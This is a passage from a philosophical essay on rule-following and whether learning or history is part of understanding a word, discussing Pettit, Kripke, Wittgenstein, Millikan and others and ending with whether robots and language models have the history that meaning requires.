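Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, tries to explain this with an imaginary history. He describes creatures like human beings except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start. He argues that if ordinary practices would reliably produce something that fits the notion of following a rule, those practices offer a good model of what human beings do.

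At first the creatures have only the abilities that a pigeon has. A pigeon that gets food by pecking at triangular doors will peck at new ones, even if they differ in colour. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he would say the same of a simple robot that behaved this way. But the pigeon just responds to one door after another, and cannot think about triangularity or try to judge it correctly.

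The creatures get further than this by acting together. To plan a hunt for a certain kind of animal, they have to think about the kind itself and assume that their partners have it in mind too. Pettit imagines that they call one such kind "tigroo". So far, though, nothing counts as a mistake in using the word. If one hunter calls an animal a tigroo and another does not, they may just give up on the hunt. Each hunter's only test of whether the word fits is her own inclination, so she cannot get it wrong, and therefore she is not trying to follow a rule.

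Teaching introduces the possibility of error. A teacher and an apprentice assume that they are trying to recognize the same kind of animal, and that trained people can usually do it. If they disagree, they conclude that one of them has missed something, perhaps because the animal was too far away. The obvious way to find out who is wrong is to ask other people and defer to the majority. Pettit stresses that they defer to identify the animal correctly, not for the sake of agreeing, much as someone might trust five witnesses over one. In time they learn which conditions mislead people, and can then discount a judgement without consulting the majority.

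Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's account may be circular because it presupposes the ability to follow rules, which it is supposed to explain. This objection has some force, since a teacher who thinks that her apprentice has got the kind wrong seems to have the idea of correctness already. Pettit answers that the creatures only need to act as they would if such a thought were true, by balking at disagreements and looking for their causes, and do not have to formulate the thought. This seems enough to explain how a practice of correction could begin. McDowell might still say that people who look for the cause of a disagreement are already trying to be right.

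### A shared slip and a solitary tally

Suppose every clerk in a country adds the same column of fifty figures and forgets to carry a 1 at the same place, so that every total is 100 too low. If agreement made an answer correct, their totals would all be correct.

Kripke does not accept that consequence. He says he is not defining the value of plus as whatever nearly everyone would answer, which would just be the dispositional theory applied to a whole community. Anyone who rechecks the column can say that everybody got it wrong, and can convince the others, because a long sum is made up of short ones and they already agree that 8 and 7 make 15 and that they should carry the 1. If nobody ever checks, Kripke can still say, as anyone who adds would, that the total is 100 too low. But it is harder for him to explain what makes the clerks wrong by their own standard, since he denies that any fact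 about them makes it true that they mean plus.

This case is no problem for McDowell, because on his view the right total never depended on what anyone went on to say. Pettit would blame the mistake on something that interfered with everyone's judgement, such as tiredness. He allows that a whole generation can go wrong in this way, and mentions a recent suggestion that people became more sensitive to violet as they evolved. Earlier generations may have missed the colour, which would explain why violet appeared in paintings only from the 1860s.

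Such errors can spread only so far. Later in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what it would be like if everyone believed that twice two is five. He can imagine people with a different arithmetic, or with a technique we wouldn't call calculating, but he questions whether they would be wrong. The clerks' error counts as a mistake in adding because most of their other sums are correct.

It is harder to know what to say about the castaway, alone since infancy, who tallies full moons by scratching marks and one month forgets to make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* dates the dispute over the community view to 1954, when A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees disagreed about whether a Robinson Crusoe alone since infancy could invent a language. Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, describes two camps of Wittgenstein's readers. One holds that following a rule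 presupposes a community that agrees about what counts as following it. The other holds that Wittgenstein's term "practice" does not mean a social practice, and that the community reading is a caricature.

McDowell holds that no one can follow a signpost without being initiated into a practice, which seems to imply that the castaway cannot follow a rule. Kripke, by contrast, allows that visitors to the island could apply their own tests to her tally and say that she was counting full moons and had missed one. He denies only that they could say this while considering her in isolation. But it is unclear whether visitors must actually arrive for her to count as following a rule. If it is enough that they could judge her if they arrived, then she can follow a rule even though no community has ever played any part in her life.

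Pettit grants in a footnote that a solitary person could conceivably notice that her responses vary, work out what disturbs them, and try to track the property that shows up when nothing disturbs them. He thinks this is unlikely, but it is easy enough to imagine. Suppose the castaway also drops a pebble into a shell at every full moon, and one day counts 31 pebbles but only 30 marks. She remembers having a fever and scratches another mark, which looks very much like correcting a mistake.

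The comparison with measuring also gives her some support. Measurement requires constant results, but one person can get those alone by measuring the same plank ten times. §242 is about communication, which takes at least two people, so it doesn't settle whether someone with nobody to talk to could use a mark correctly.

David Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, raises a more serious worry. He compares the mind to a measuring device that ought to stay constant, and asks whether Crusoe's use of words might have changed without his noticing. If the castaway gradually comes to treat any bright moon as full, she will add both extra marks and extra pebbles, so comparing them will not reveal the change. Another person would probably not change in the same way at the same time. But whole communities can also change together, as when a word's meaning slowly shifts over centuries. Company therefore protects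 against unnoticed change better than solitude, but this does not show that correct use is impossible alone. The agreement claim is strong for shared words but much more doubtful when extended to every possible use of a sign.

Claudine Verheggen distinguishes two social views of language. On what she calls the communitarian view, having a first language depends on meaning by one's words what the members of some community mean by them. On the interpersonalist view, which she defends, it depends on having used at least some of one's words to communicate with others. The castaway has no first language on either view. But "having used" refers to the speaker's past, so interpersonalism, stated this way, also involves a version of the history claim.

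### Finite communities

A community's dispositions are finite, just like one person's, so the sceptic can adjust quus to fit them too. If Anna's dispositions can't establish that she means plus, adding her neighbours' dispositions doesn't seem to help.

Kripke can reply that he never used the community's dispositions to determine what "plus" means, though this leaves him with the doubts about coherence. A defender of the agreement claim can reply more simply that the claim gives only a necessary condition. People cannot measure a table unless their rulers keep their length, but the rigidity of the rulers doesn't determine how long the table is. Similarly, people may have to agree about most sums for there to be such a thing as addition, while something else determines which function they are computing. This saves the agreement claim but leaves the sceptic's original question unanswered.

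Pettit needs a fuller answer, because he says more about what words refer to. On his view, something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers in ideal, unhindered conditions. It's hard to say what the corresponding conditions would be for a sum too long for any brain to work out.

Even with short sums, the sceptic can ask what counts as a hindrance. Jared Warren holds that for Jones to mean plus is for her to have a stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal conditions, when she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that Jones might mean some other function and reliably get it wrong, by giving the sum, when she is clear-headed. To rule this out, Warren seems to need to include her meaning plus among the normal conditions. Pettit's account has the same difficulty. His creatures look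 for hindrances when they disagree, so they would have no reason to look for one that affected them all equally, unless some later disagreement revealed it.

### Whether meaning involves norms

When Kripke objects to dispositional accounts of meaning, he assumes that what a speaker means has consequences for what she ought to say. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject this assumption in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They accept that "green" applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to other things. But they think this only sorts uses of the word into true and false ones, and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Someone who lies by calling a red tomato green still means green by "green", and if she shouldn't have said it, that is because she shouldn't deceive people.

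They also deny that rules could give thoughts their content. To be guided by a rule, a thinker must have some attitude towards it, such as accepting it, and that attitude already has a content. Explaining the attitude's content by a further rule would lead to a regress.

Daniel Whiting defends the view that meaning is normative by treating its obligations as defeasible. Other considerations can outweigh a speaker's obligation not to misapply "green", just as an emergency can outweigh a promise. This position is consistent, but it isn't obvious that the liar has violated an obligation about the word as well as wronging her listener. Miller addresses the regress by drawing on McDowell to argue that someone trained in a practice can accept a rule and act on it without any further inference. That would stop a regress of applications, but it still assumes that she can accept a rule with a definite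 content.

The agreement claim can be true either way, because it requires only that words have correct and incorrect uses, which Glüer and Wikforss accept. McDowell can also keep much of his objection. He can say that the clerks' total is false whatever anyone says, without adding that the meaning of "plus" obliged them to write a different one.

### What a learner has to do

The agreement claim requires nothing of a learner's past, but it is less clear what it requires of her now. Kripke's conditions come close to requiring only conformity. If Jones's answers match other people's often enough, and his mistakes look like mistakes in adding, then others are entitled to say that he means plus. Pettit's creatures also treat a disagreement as a sign that someone has gone wrong, and are prepared to find that the mistake was their own.

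The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 shows why conformity may not be enough. If he had said, when his teacher corrected him, that he had lost his place, she would have had good reason to think that he was adding two and had slipped. Instead he insisted that he had gone on in the same way, which suggested that he was following a different rule. His earlier answers could not have shown her this, because they all matched hers. A pupil's response to correction is still not conclusive evidence, since the sceptic can reinterpret it as he reinterprets everything else.

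Being responsive to correction requires being able to assess a correction and sometimes reject it. A clerk who changes his total whenever a colleague frowns will end up agreeing with everyone, but he isn't keeping track of the sum. He must be able to check a correction, for instance by adding up the column again, and keep his total if it is right, even when all the others have made the same mistake.

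She does not have to do this often. Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle followed by a cowboy who steps in only if an animal goes off course. An experienced adder works by habit almost all the time, but she is still following the rule if a strange result would make her stop and check. Whether she would do so depends on her present dispositions. A duplicate made by lightning could meet this condition as soon as it existed, if an objection would lead it to check its sums as it would have led the original to.

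## The view that learning is only a cause of understanding

If understanding addition depends on how someone would respond to a correction today, her schooling may be only the usual way of coming to respond like that. In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein says something similar about one kind of teaching. He distinguishes two ways a lesson can be related to what the pupil does afterwards, and both sides of the dispute can cite him.

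### A drill and a rule

Wittgenstein introduces the subject with a water diviner who claims to feel in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. Wittgenstein asks how the diviner learned to use the words "three feet" for a feeling. If the diviner had dug for water whenever he had a certain feeling, and had matched his feelings to the depths he measured, nobody would be puzzled about what he meant. So asking how someone learned a word can be a way of asking what they mean by it. This does not settle how the learning is related to the later use.

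People can estimate lengths by eye with or without a rule. One person says that a building is about sixty feet high because it has four storeys, each about fifteen feet high. He is using a rule that he could write down. Another person says that something just looks like a yard, and he may have done nothing except look and speak.

Wittgenstein's main example is the word "yellow". A teacher repeatedly points to a yellow patch and says the word, and later tells the pupil to choose a yellow ball from a bag. The pupil takes one, and he need not have first imagined something yellow and then looked for a ball to match. If the teacher had told him to imagine a yellow patch instead, nobody would think that he had to imagine one patch in order to imagine another.

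Teaching may be a drill that builds up an association in the pupil, much as an electrician connects a switch to a bulb. If the pupil forgets what a word means, the connection has broken. Such a drill causes the pupil's understanding, but it is only a hypothesis that he needed the drill in order to understand. Wittgenstein says that a person could conceivably go through all the processes of understanding and obeying without ever having been taught the language, though he admits that this seems extremely paradoxical.

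Alternatively, the teaching may have given the pupil a rule that he uses when he obeys. Suppose he carries a chart with colour words next to coloured squares. He runs his finger from "yellow" to its square and compares the balls with it. Wittgenstein then calls the rule "involved" in the pupil's understanding, because the chart is part of the process. This differs from merely acting in accordance with a rule. A pupil who has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 may write 1, 4, 9, 16, but many rules fit that list, as they do any finite list. If he writes out the formula for squaring and works from it, only that rule is involved.

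Those who think that learning is only a cause of understanding can quote Wittgenstein's remarks about the drill, and his remark that teaching, as the history of what the pupil does later, "drops out of our considerations". Defenders of training can quote his remarks about the chart, because there something the teacher supplied has become part of the understanding.

The defender can also use his distinction between reasons and causes. Suppose a man paints a patch when told to "paint me a red patch", and someone asks why he chose that colour. If he says that his teacher once showed him the colour while saying "red", and that it has come to mind ever since, he has given a cause. If he holds up the teacher's sample and points out that the colours match, he has given a reason. He can give this reason even if he painted the patch automatically, without looking at the sample, so something from a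 lesson can justify what he did without having guided him as he did it.

But the chart doesn't give the defender enough support, because the pupil uses the chart he has now and could have picked out the same ball in the same way if he had found the chart in the street. Wittgenstein writes that a rule, so far as it interests him, "does not act at a distance". Both halves of the passage therefore count against the version of the history claim that says nobody can understand a word without being taught it. They don't count against Davidson's version, because a person can have dealt with yellow things in the past without any teaching.

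The claim about teaching practice also still holds, because a chart that people in a town use to teach and check "yellow" is a standard even for someone who found his copy in the street. However, the *Blue Book* makes the chart look more self-sufficient than the *Investigations* does, since in the *Investigations* a table is useless without a technique for reading it.

### Lessons as illustrations

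If how a pupil learned a word is not part of understanding it, why did Wittgenstein go on describing lessons for the rest of his life? Malcolm offered an explanation in 1966. According to Williams, he treated the lessons as a way to show the grammar of a concept, by which Wittgenstein meant the rules for using the word. Lessons are especially useful for separating criteria from symptoms. Water falling from the clouds is a criterion for rain because it is part of what people mean by "rain", whereas a falling barometer is a symptom that people have found to accompany rain. A parent teaching a child the word would take her to the window, not to the barometer. Thinking about the lesson makes the difference easier to see, but on this account a philosopher could describe the difference without mentioning children, and how children actually learn the word is irrelevant.

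Some of Wittgenstein's own remarks, which Stickney quotes in *Wittgenstein's Relevance to Philosophy of Education*, support this reading. Wittgenstein says that "We all learn the same multiplication table" might be a remark about schools, but might also be an observation about the concept of the multiplication table. After asking how one teaches a child to take things together in arithmetic, he says he is making a remark about concepts, "not about teaching methods". Stickney reports that philosophers generally agree that these scenes of teaching do not amount to a theory of how children learn.

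Simpson denies that the talk of teaching is merely a stylistic device, and another remark that Stickney quotes gives him some support. In *Zettel*, a collection of notes, Wittgenstein suggests that an education quite different from ours might be the foundation of quite different concepts, and adds that essentially different concepts are imaginable only in this way. If lessons merely illustrated concepts, it would be odd if we had to imagine a different education to imagine different concepts. But Wittgenstein also says that these people's lives would run on differently, so perhaps their concepts would differ because of how they lived rather than how they had learned.

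On Malcolm's reading, Wittgenstein does not support the history claim, though this doesn't show that the claim is false. The reading also reverses the teaching-practice claim, since it holds that adults teach "rain" by showing a child falling water because that is what the word already means. This is plausible for an established word, but less so for "teal" in a town that introduced the word with a sample card, because the word had no earlier meaning for the card to illustrate. The reading doesn't affect the agreement claim, because a philosopher can hold that people must mostly agree about when it is raining without saying anything about how they learned the word.

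### What the trainee brings

Even if training is only a cause of understanding, it may be too weak to produce a concept by itself. Luntley (2012), in *Training, Training, Training*, takes Wittgenstein's word *Abrichtung* to mean conditioning, the kind people use on horses. A richer kind of upbringing, in which the learner already understood what was going on, could not explain how understanding begins. But something must still explain why conditioning leads to concepts in children and not in horses.

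Luntley finds the same difficulty in learning any skill. A learner has to practise something other than what she cannot yet do, like the cyclist who learns to balance by aiming straight ahead. It is not obvious why this should help. In one example, an archer practises keeping her shoulders low. Once she does this without thinking, she begins to feel the muscles in her back drawing the bow, and in time she can use them properly whatever the position of her shoulders.

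Keeping her shoulders low allowed the archer to notice something new, but she still had to notice it. Luntley concludes that learners move beyond what they have mastered through conscious attention, which can reach only a little further each time. Similarly, a teacher who points to a ball directs a child's attention but does not create it. Luntley thinks children also bring an inquisitiveness that makes them look for patterns. On his view, people have culture because of what they are, not the other way around.

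Luntley had defended learning by reasoning in an earlier article, and Stickney (2008) made three objections to it in *Training and Mastery of Techniques in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*. Stickney argues, first, that Luntley cannot abolish the distinction between training and reasoning while recommending reasoning; second, that he cannot play down training in Wittgenstein's philosophy or credit Wittgenstein with a rationalist model of learning; and third, that he cannot use empirical research to solve the philosophical problems he is discussing.

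Stickney follows José Medina, who holds that training gradually gives a novice autonomy within the rules, a fluency that only other skilled performers can recognize. Wittgenstein's example is playing the piano with expression. He says one would have to explain a whole culture to explain what that is.

The piano example shows why it would be a mistake to look for mastery only in the learner's head. But Luntley asks how a beginner gets started. Even if a culture determines which performances are expressive, that doesn't explain why a child who grows up with a piano can learn to play it expressively and the family dog cannot.

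An (2023) answers Luntley more directly in *On ‘Directing the Child’s Attention’*, arguing that children do not start out with the kind of attention Luntley describes. An uses Wittgenstein's examples of attending to the colour blue by comparing two samples, mixing paint to match the sky, or noticing that the weather is clearing. He concludes that people attend to a colour only as part of some activity, and that children learn such activities with other people. He grants that infants may react instinctively to faces and voices, which gives them a start, but argues that they need someone to respond. If nobody does, the infant is likely to become distressed and give up.

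An concedes that training works on something it did not create. His best point is that what training starts from may be much less than the ability to attend to a shape or colour. He does not show that a child's past exchanges are part of her ability once she has it. He compares being responsive to riding a bicycle, which depends on how the rider, the bicycle and the surroundings work together. This comparison does not make the ability depend on how it was learned.

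Luntley's argument counts more against Williams's account of how training works than against any of the three claims. A defender of the history claim can agree that a learner must bring attention to her dealings with the world, and still say that she needs to have had those dealings. The town's card is also still the standard for "teal", however attentively a pupil studies it.

Luntley later went further, concluding that no prescriptive norms govern what people learn to do with words. He used Wittgenstein's comparison of a rule to a garden path, which people follow with a sense of allegiance but without feeling that they must. The agreement claim can stand even if Luntley is right, or if Glüer and Wikforss are.

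### Fitting what came before

Attention may help the archer find the right movement, but she also has to recognize that it is right. The University of Warwick notes on training present this as a problem for Luntley's account. If a movement or a use of a word is right only because it falls under a certain concept, the learner needs the concept before she can tell that she has succeeded. The notes therefore raise the question of whether there is a simpler notion of being right.

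Ginsborg describes a sense of what fits, which she calls primitive normativity. A one-year-old playing a clapping game with an adult can learn to clap in her turn long before she has the concept of clapping or a rule about when to do it. Ginsborg thinks that the child can still, in some sense, recognize her clap as the thing to do. Similarly, someone who looks where a hand is pointing takes that to be the fitting response to the gesture, rather than just reacting by reflex. This sense is primitive because it doesn't consist in seeing that an action conforms to a rule, and because creatures without language can have it.

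Ginsborg uses this idea to reverse the usual explanation of rule-following. The pupil counts as grasping "add two" because he reliably sees what fits at each step, so he does not need to grasp the rule to see that 1002 comes next. If a sceptic suggests that he was following some deviant rule all along, the pupil can reply that 1002 is what ought to come after his earlier numbers, whichever rule it was.

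Ginsborg argues that the pupil need not be following even a very general rule, such as "do the same as before". She cites Wittgenstein's case of someone who continues the series 1, 3, 5, 7 and wonders whether he is doing the same thing each time or something different. He can wonder about this without doubting what comes next. Children also have to learn the word "same" from examples, such as matching colours and continuing patterns. A child must be able to see that a new use of the word fits the earlier ones before she has the concept it expresses.

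One objection to this reply is that the child would need the concept of correctness too. Ginsborg thinks a child can see that a step is correct without having learned to use the word "correct". Adults teach such words through tone of voice and gestures, which the child understands without being taught.

The harder case for Ginsborg is the pupil who writes 1004, because he also thinks that his number fits. She says he is wrong because 1004 does not fit what he wrote before. But a sceptic can ask what makes that so, other than that nearly everyone else sees it differently. If there is no other answer, correctness depends on agreement. In this article Ginsborg sets aside the readings that appeal to a community and doesn't argue against them. Her account makes it plausible that a child has a sense of correctness before taking part in a community's judgements. But it leaves open whether that sense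 could be accurate or inaccurate without any community, so the claim that correctness depends on agreement survives.

The past also matters on her account, because a child who calls a new thing red is continuing a series of uses that may go back years, and which new use fits depends on the earlier ones. Those earlier uses need not be the child's own, just as a newcomer could see how to continue a row of dots that someone else had drawn. Her account therefore doesn't support the idea that a speaker must have been through the lessons herself, but it gives some support to the teaching-practice claim, since different examples would call for different continuations.

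### Whether anyone can learn a concept

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a new concept if learning means forming and testing hypotheses. Suppose an experimenter shows a woman some cards and says which of them are "dax". She guesses that the dax cards are the striped ones, and the next few cards fit her guess. She needed the concept of being striped to make this guess. The University of Warwick notes point out that Fodor's argument applies to the result of the test as well as to the hypothesis. A new card confirms her guess only if she can tell that it is striped. So she has learned a word for a concept she already had.

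Luntley restates the argument in terms of experience. To learn from experience what the members of a kind have in common, a person has to experience them as alike in the relevant way, and if she can do that, she already has the concept. He thinks replacing experience with activity doesn't remove the difficulty, because an activity can teach her about the kind only if she already treats the things involved as members of it.

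People can build a complex concept, such as that of a striped square, from simpler ones. But Fodor held that most ordinary concepts, such as that of a tiger, are not built from simpler ones. He concluded that they must either be innate or be acquired by brute causation, as someone might acquire one from a bump on the head, without having learned anything that supports it.

Eric Margolis describes another possibility in *How to Acquire a Concept* (1998). He starts from Fodor's own theory of content, on which, roughly, someone has the concept of a tiger if she has a mental symbol with the right kind of lawlike link to tigers. He then explains what could keep that link in place. A child sees a few tigers and remembers what they look like. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that causes their appearance. So she applies the same symbol to other tigers, even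 a white one, and stops applying it to a dog in a tiger costume when the costume comes off.

Margolis calls whatever maintains the link a sustaining mechanism. Once the child has acquired this mechanism, she has the concept, without having to test a hypothesis that already contained it. She did not acquire the concept by brute causation either, because she used what she had learned about tigers.

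This does not explain how someone could get concepts from nothing, since the child must be able to register stripes and shapes before she can remember what a tiger looks like. A follower of Fodor could also object that she only learned what tigers look like, and that the last step, from knowing this to having the concept, was not learning. Even so, what she learned would have caused her to gain a concept she was not born with.

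On Margolis's account, learning is a cause of having a concept, not a constituent of it. Someone born with the same mechanism would have the concept of a tiger before she had met one. If this is right, the history claim is false, even in Davidson's version. This conclusion follows from the theory that a suitable link is enough for having the concept, not from Fodor's argument about learning. Someone could accept Fodor's argument and still say that an innate symbol becomes a concept only when its owner has had dealings with tigers.

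The teaching-practice claim could be true even if every concept were innate. If children only learn which words go with the concepts they already have, how adults teach "teal" still helps determine which concept the word expresses. Fodor's argument is incompatible with Williams's stronger view, that the concept does not exist independently of the training.

The argument about learning does not affect the agreement claim, but the theory of content conflicts with it, because one person's symbol could be linked to tigers whether or not anyone agreed with her. Margolis does allow that other people can be part of a sustaining mechanism. For example, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may have a concept of elms because she would defer to people who can.

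### The genetic fallacy

Anyone who holds that training is part of understanding may be accused of the genetic fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about what something is, or how good it is, merely from how it came about. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with some of his formulas, but mathematicians still had to check whether they were true. Similarly, a pupil may have learned to add by doing drills, but it does not follow that the drills are part of being able to add.

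The charge is fair against Williams's step from how infants acquire techniques to what it is to have one. But it doesn't apply to the agreement claim, which isn't about origins at all, or to the teaching-practice claim, which isn't about how any particular speaker learned her words. The townspeople use their card to settle disputes about "teal" today, and if they adopted a different card tomorrow, their childhood lessons would not keep the old standard in force.

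Calling the history claim a fallacy assumes what it is supposed to prove, that understanding does not depend on its origin. The origin of a thing is sometimes part of what it is. A mark is a scar only if a wound caused it, and a person can remember falling off a pony only if she once fell off one, however vividly she pictures it. Perhaps understanding is like remembering in this respect, or perhaps it is more like being able to swim, an ability a person could have whatever her past.

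There is some reason to think that learning is only a cause of understanding. An employer can test whether an applicant understands German by asking him what a German letter says, without asking for proof that he took lessons. This shows little by itself, since a bank clerk also judges a banknote by how it looks and feels, even though a note is genuine because of where it came from. But if the clerk discovers that the note came from a forger's cellar, she takes back her judgement. If the employer discovered that the applicant had got his German from a blow to the head, she would be astonished, but she would have no reason to deny that he had understood the letter. So it seems that he could understand German without having learned it. The example has less force against Davidson, because the applicant has spent his life among letters, bread and trains, and only his German words for them are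 new.

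## The view that the right history matters, with or without teachers

Unlike the applicant who got his German from a blow to the head, Swampman has never lived among the things its words stand for. Davidson says Swampman can't mean what he does by "house", because it never learned the sound in a setting that could give the sound that meaning. A teacher would matter only as one way of getting a past among houses.

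The lightning story illustrates this view, but Davidson says his argument for it needs no science fiction. He starts from how anyone finds out what another person means. If only seeing the moon causes a woman to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". He thinks the causal link that guides the interpreter also helps give the sentence its meaning. Not every word needs its own link, since people can learn "moon" without ever seeing the moon. But he holds that thought and language as a whole must rest on direct historical connections with things.

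The view does not require a speaker to share a community's standards. Davidson recalls having believed that inflammation of the joints was arthritis only if calcium deposits caused it. Tyler Burge argues that someone with this false belief still means by "arthritis" what his community means. Davidson disagrees. If he and a better-informed friend both say that Carl has arthritis, someone reporting this to a distant doctor ought to add that Davidson has a narrower condition in mind, which suggests that his and his friend's thoughts differ. Davidson keeps one social requirement, that another person must be able to work out what a speaker means, but this does not depend on who taught the speaker, or whether anyone did.

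Davidson's argument from interpretation supports less than he wants. An interpreter who met Swampman on its first evening would hear it say "moon" when the moon came out, and could understand it as easily as she could understand Davidson. Davidson would have her wait until Swampman had acquired a history, and he takes the same view of artificially made things in a footnote. But it isn't clear why she should have to wait if she already understands it.

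### A rat, a light and a bar

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offers a better reason for caring about the past, which is that it can explain how an inner state can be wrong. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) sets out the theory, which comes from Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). The theory starts with indication. One thing indicates another if it would not have happened without the other, as smoke indicates fire and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. Indication can't be wrong, because if a short circuit rings the bell, the bell doesn't indicate a visitor at all.

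Error becomes possible when something has the job of indicating. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes. The designer put it there to indicate the temperature, so it represents the temperature, and a faulty strip misrepresents it. Dretske, quoted by Egan in *How to Think about Mental Content*, stresses the possibility of error because only a system that can get things wrong has, in getting them right, "something approximating meaning".

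Dretske thinks learning can give a rat's inner states functions, even though the rat has no designer. Suppose pressing a bar in a rat's box produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain also occurs only when the light is on, but at first it doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. On Dretske's theory, the state now has the function of indicating this, and is a belief or something close to one. A duplicate of the trained rat created by lightning would press the bar at the same times, but its brain state would not have come to cause pressing because of anything it indicated.

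Stich doubts that a state's job can determine a single thing for it to represent. The rat's brain state also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the bar will produce food. In another of his examples, a dog's owner fumbles with the lock and beats the dog when he comes home drunk, so the dog learns to hide in the basement when it hears the fumbling. The dog's inner state might have the job of indicating the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating, and Stich can find no way to choose among them.

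He raises a related problem about what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and the harmless viceroy looks just like a monarch. The bird's state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but where both are common it indicates only that a butterfly is one or the other. Somewhere between these places, there is no answer to which of these the state indicates, and so no answer to whether a bird that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake. The pupil's examples raise a similar difficulty. Dretske's theory says that having a concept requires a past, but the same past can fit more than one concept, just as a list of numbers can.

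### Purposes instead of dispositions

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, thinks that the right kind of history can determine whether a person means plus or quus. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) accepts Kripke's argument that dispositions cannot set the standard for correct use, but holds that purposes can, since a person may fail to achieve a purpose. If having a purpose always meant stating it to oneself, however, the statement would need interpreting, and the regress would start again. So she concludes that the most basic purposes are unexpressed.

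She takes these purposes to be biological. On her account, a mechanism's purpose is what earlier mechanisms of its kind did that explains why the kind has survived. Hearts also make a noise, but their purpose is to pump blood, since animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped it.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly straight at a female but turns and accelerates along a line that will intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land worked out the rule he follows, using the facts that females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second. It depends only on the moving image in his eye:

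turn = angle of the image off centre − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°,

with the velocity in degrees per second. For an image 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees in the direction that the minus sign indicates.

Millikan then constructs an insect version of quus. Suppose no female has ever produced an image with a clockwise velocity between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the male stays put in that range. Millikan answers that the exception plays no part in explaining why the male's ancestors caught females. Millikan compares this to her coat, which keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining in winter.

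She can give the same answer even if all normal hoverflies have a blind spot in that range. Their dispositions would then fit the quoverfly rule, but staying put never helped an ancestor mate, so their purpose would still be to make the turn. A blind male also has this purpose, though he has no disposition to turn. Someone who always forgets to carry can likewise have the purpose of adding, and that purpose can cover sums too large for anyone to work out.

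Nobody is born with the purpose of adding, so Millikan needs learned purposes as well. Rats have evolved a general rule of avoiding the taste of whatever they ate before falling ill. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, avoiding the taste of soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has eaten soap before and an infection caused the illness. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle also has a new purpose, which it acquired by using inherited ways of getting food in unusual circumstances. Millikan thinks that what a person means by "plus" likewise follows from her training in arithmetic together with whatever general rules govern how humans form concepts.

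The weak point is that nobody has stated those general rules. For the rat, "avoid soap" follows from the rule and the illness, but for Anna there is no comparable derivation that yields plus and excludes quus. Millikan leaves the details to psychologists. She also assumes that some properties are natural and others are artificial, as "grue" is. This seems fair, but a sceptic who did not grant it would not accept her point about the coat. Still, she has described a kind of fact that could make Anna's answer right, which Kripke's sceptic said did not exist.

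The community plays only a small part in this account. Teachers supply some of the experience from which a learner gets her purposes. But Millikan compares speaking truly to jackstraws, a game in which players try to pick up one straw without moving the others. Whether the other straws moved doesn't depend on what the players agree about.

### Wittgenstein and the robots

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, finds a history condition in Wittgenstein and applies it to machines. Proudfoot (2004), in *Robots and Rule-following*, compares him with the mathematician Alan Turing, an early advocate of building intelligent robots. Both thought that whether a machine is intelligent depends on more than what is inside it. But Turing considered only its behaviour, whereas Wittgenstein also considered its history and environment. The argument against thinking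 machines runs as follows:

1. Using language, having concepts and reasoning all require following rules, not just behaving as the rules require.
2. Whether something follows a rule depends on its history and environment as well as its behaviour.
3. Most future computers and robots, and perhaps all of them, will lack the right history and environment.
4. So most of them, and perhaps all, will not use language, have concepts or reason, however well they behave.

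Proudfoot thinks this supports researchers who want to build powerful information-processing systems rather than artificial minds. She does not take it as an argument against artificial intelligence in general.

Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, uses the robot Kismet to illustrate what convincing behaviour may lack. Kismet was a robot head with movable features, and its designer, Cynthia Breazeal, said that it smiled if people played with it nicely. When one man put his face very close to it, it drew back with a look of annoyance, and he rolled his chair away and apologized. Proudfoot grants that Kismet smiled in the sense in which a drawing of a face can smile. But she holds that a smile in the full sense is a conventional gesture, which must belong to a normal, changing play of expressions and have a place in human life. She thinks an infant's first smiles also fall short of this,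 though they come closer than a robot's.

Premise 3 is the premise most likely to be false of a system trained on human text and feedback. Kismet's expressions came from its designers, whereas a language model's weights come from an enormous amount of writing that people produced for their own purposes, and from people's ratings of its replies. People then use its answers and complain when they are wrong. If the right history has to include taking part in activities such as fetching slabs or buying apples, reading about them will not be enough. If it only has to connect a system's present use of words with an established practice, training on text seems a good candidate.

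Premise 2 combines a condition about a machine's environment with one about its individual past, and Wittgenstein's texts do not support the two equally. The signpost passage and the *Blue Book*'s remarks on drill are easier to reconcile with the first, since in both Wittgenstein describes a learner's own training as a cause.

### Three networks with the same weights

The theories are easier to compare using cases that differ only in their history. Suppose three machines run networks with identical weights, and each is connected to a camera and outputs "moon" when the moon is in view. A training program adjusted the first machine's weights using a hundred thousand labelled photographs. An engineer copied those weights onto the second machine. A random-number generator independently produced the same weights for the third. This is possible but extremely unlikely. Even for a network with only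 a thousand 16-bit weights, the chance would be 1 in 2 to the power 16,000, or about 1 in 10 to the power 4,816.

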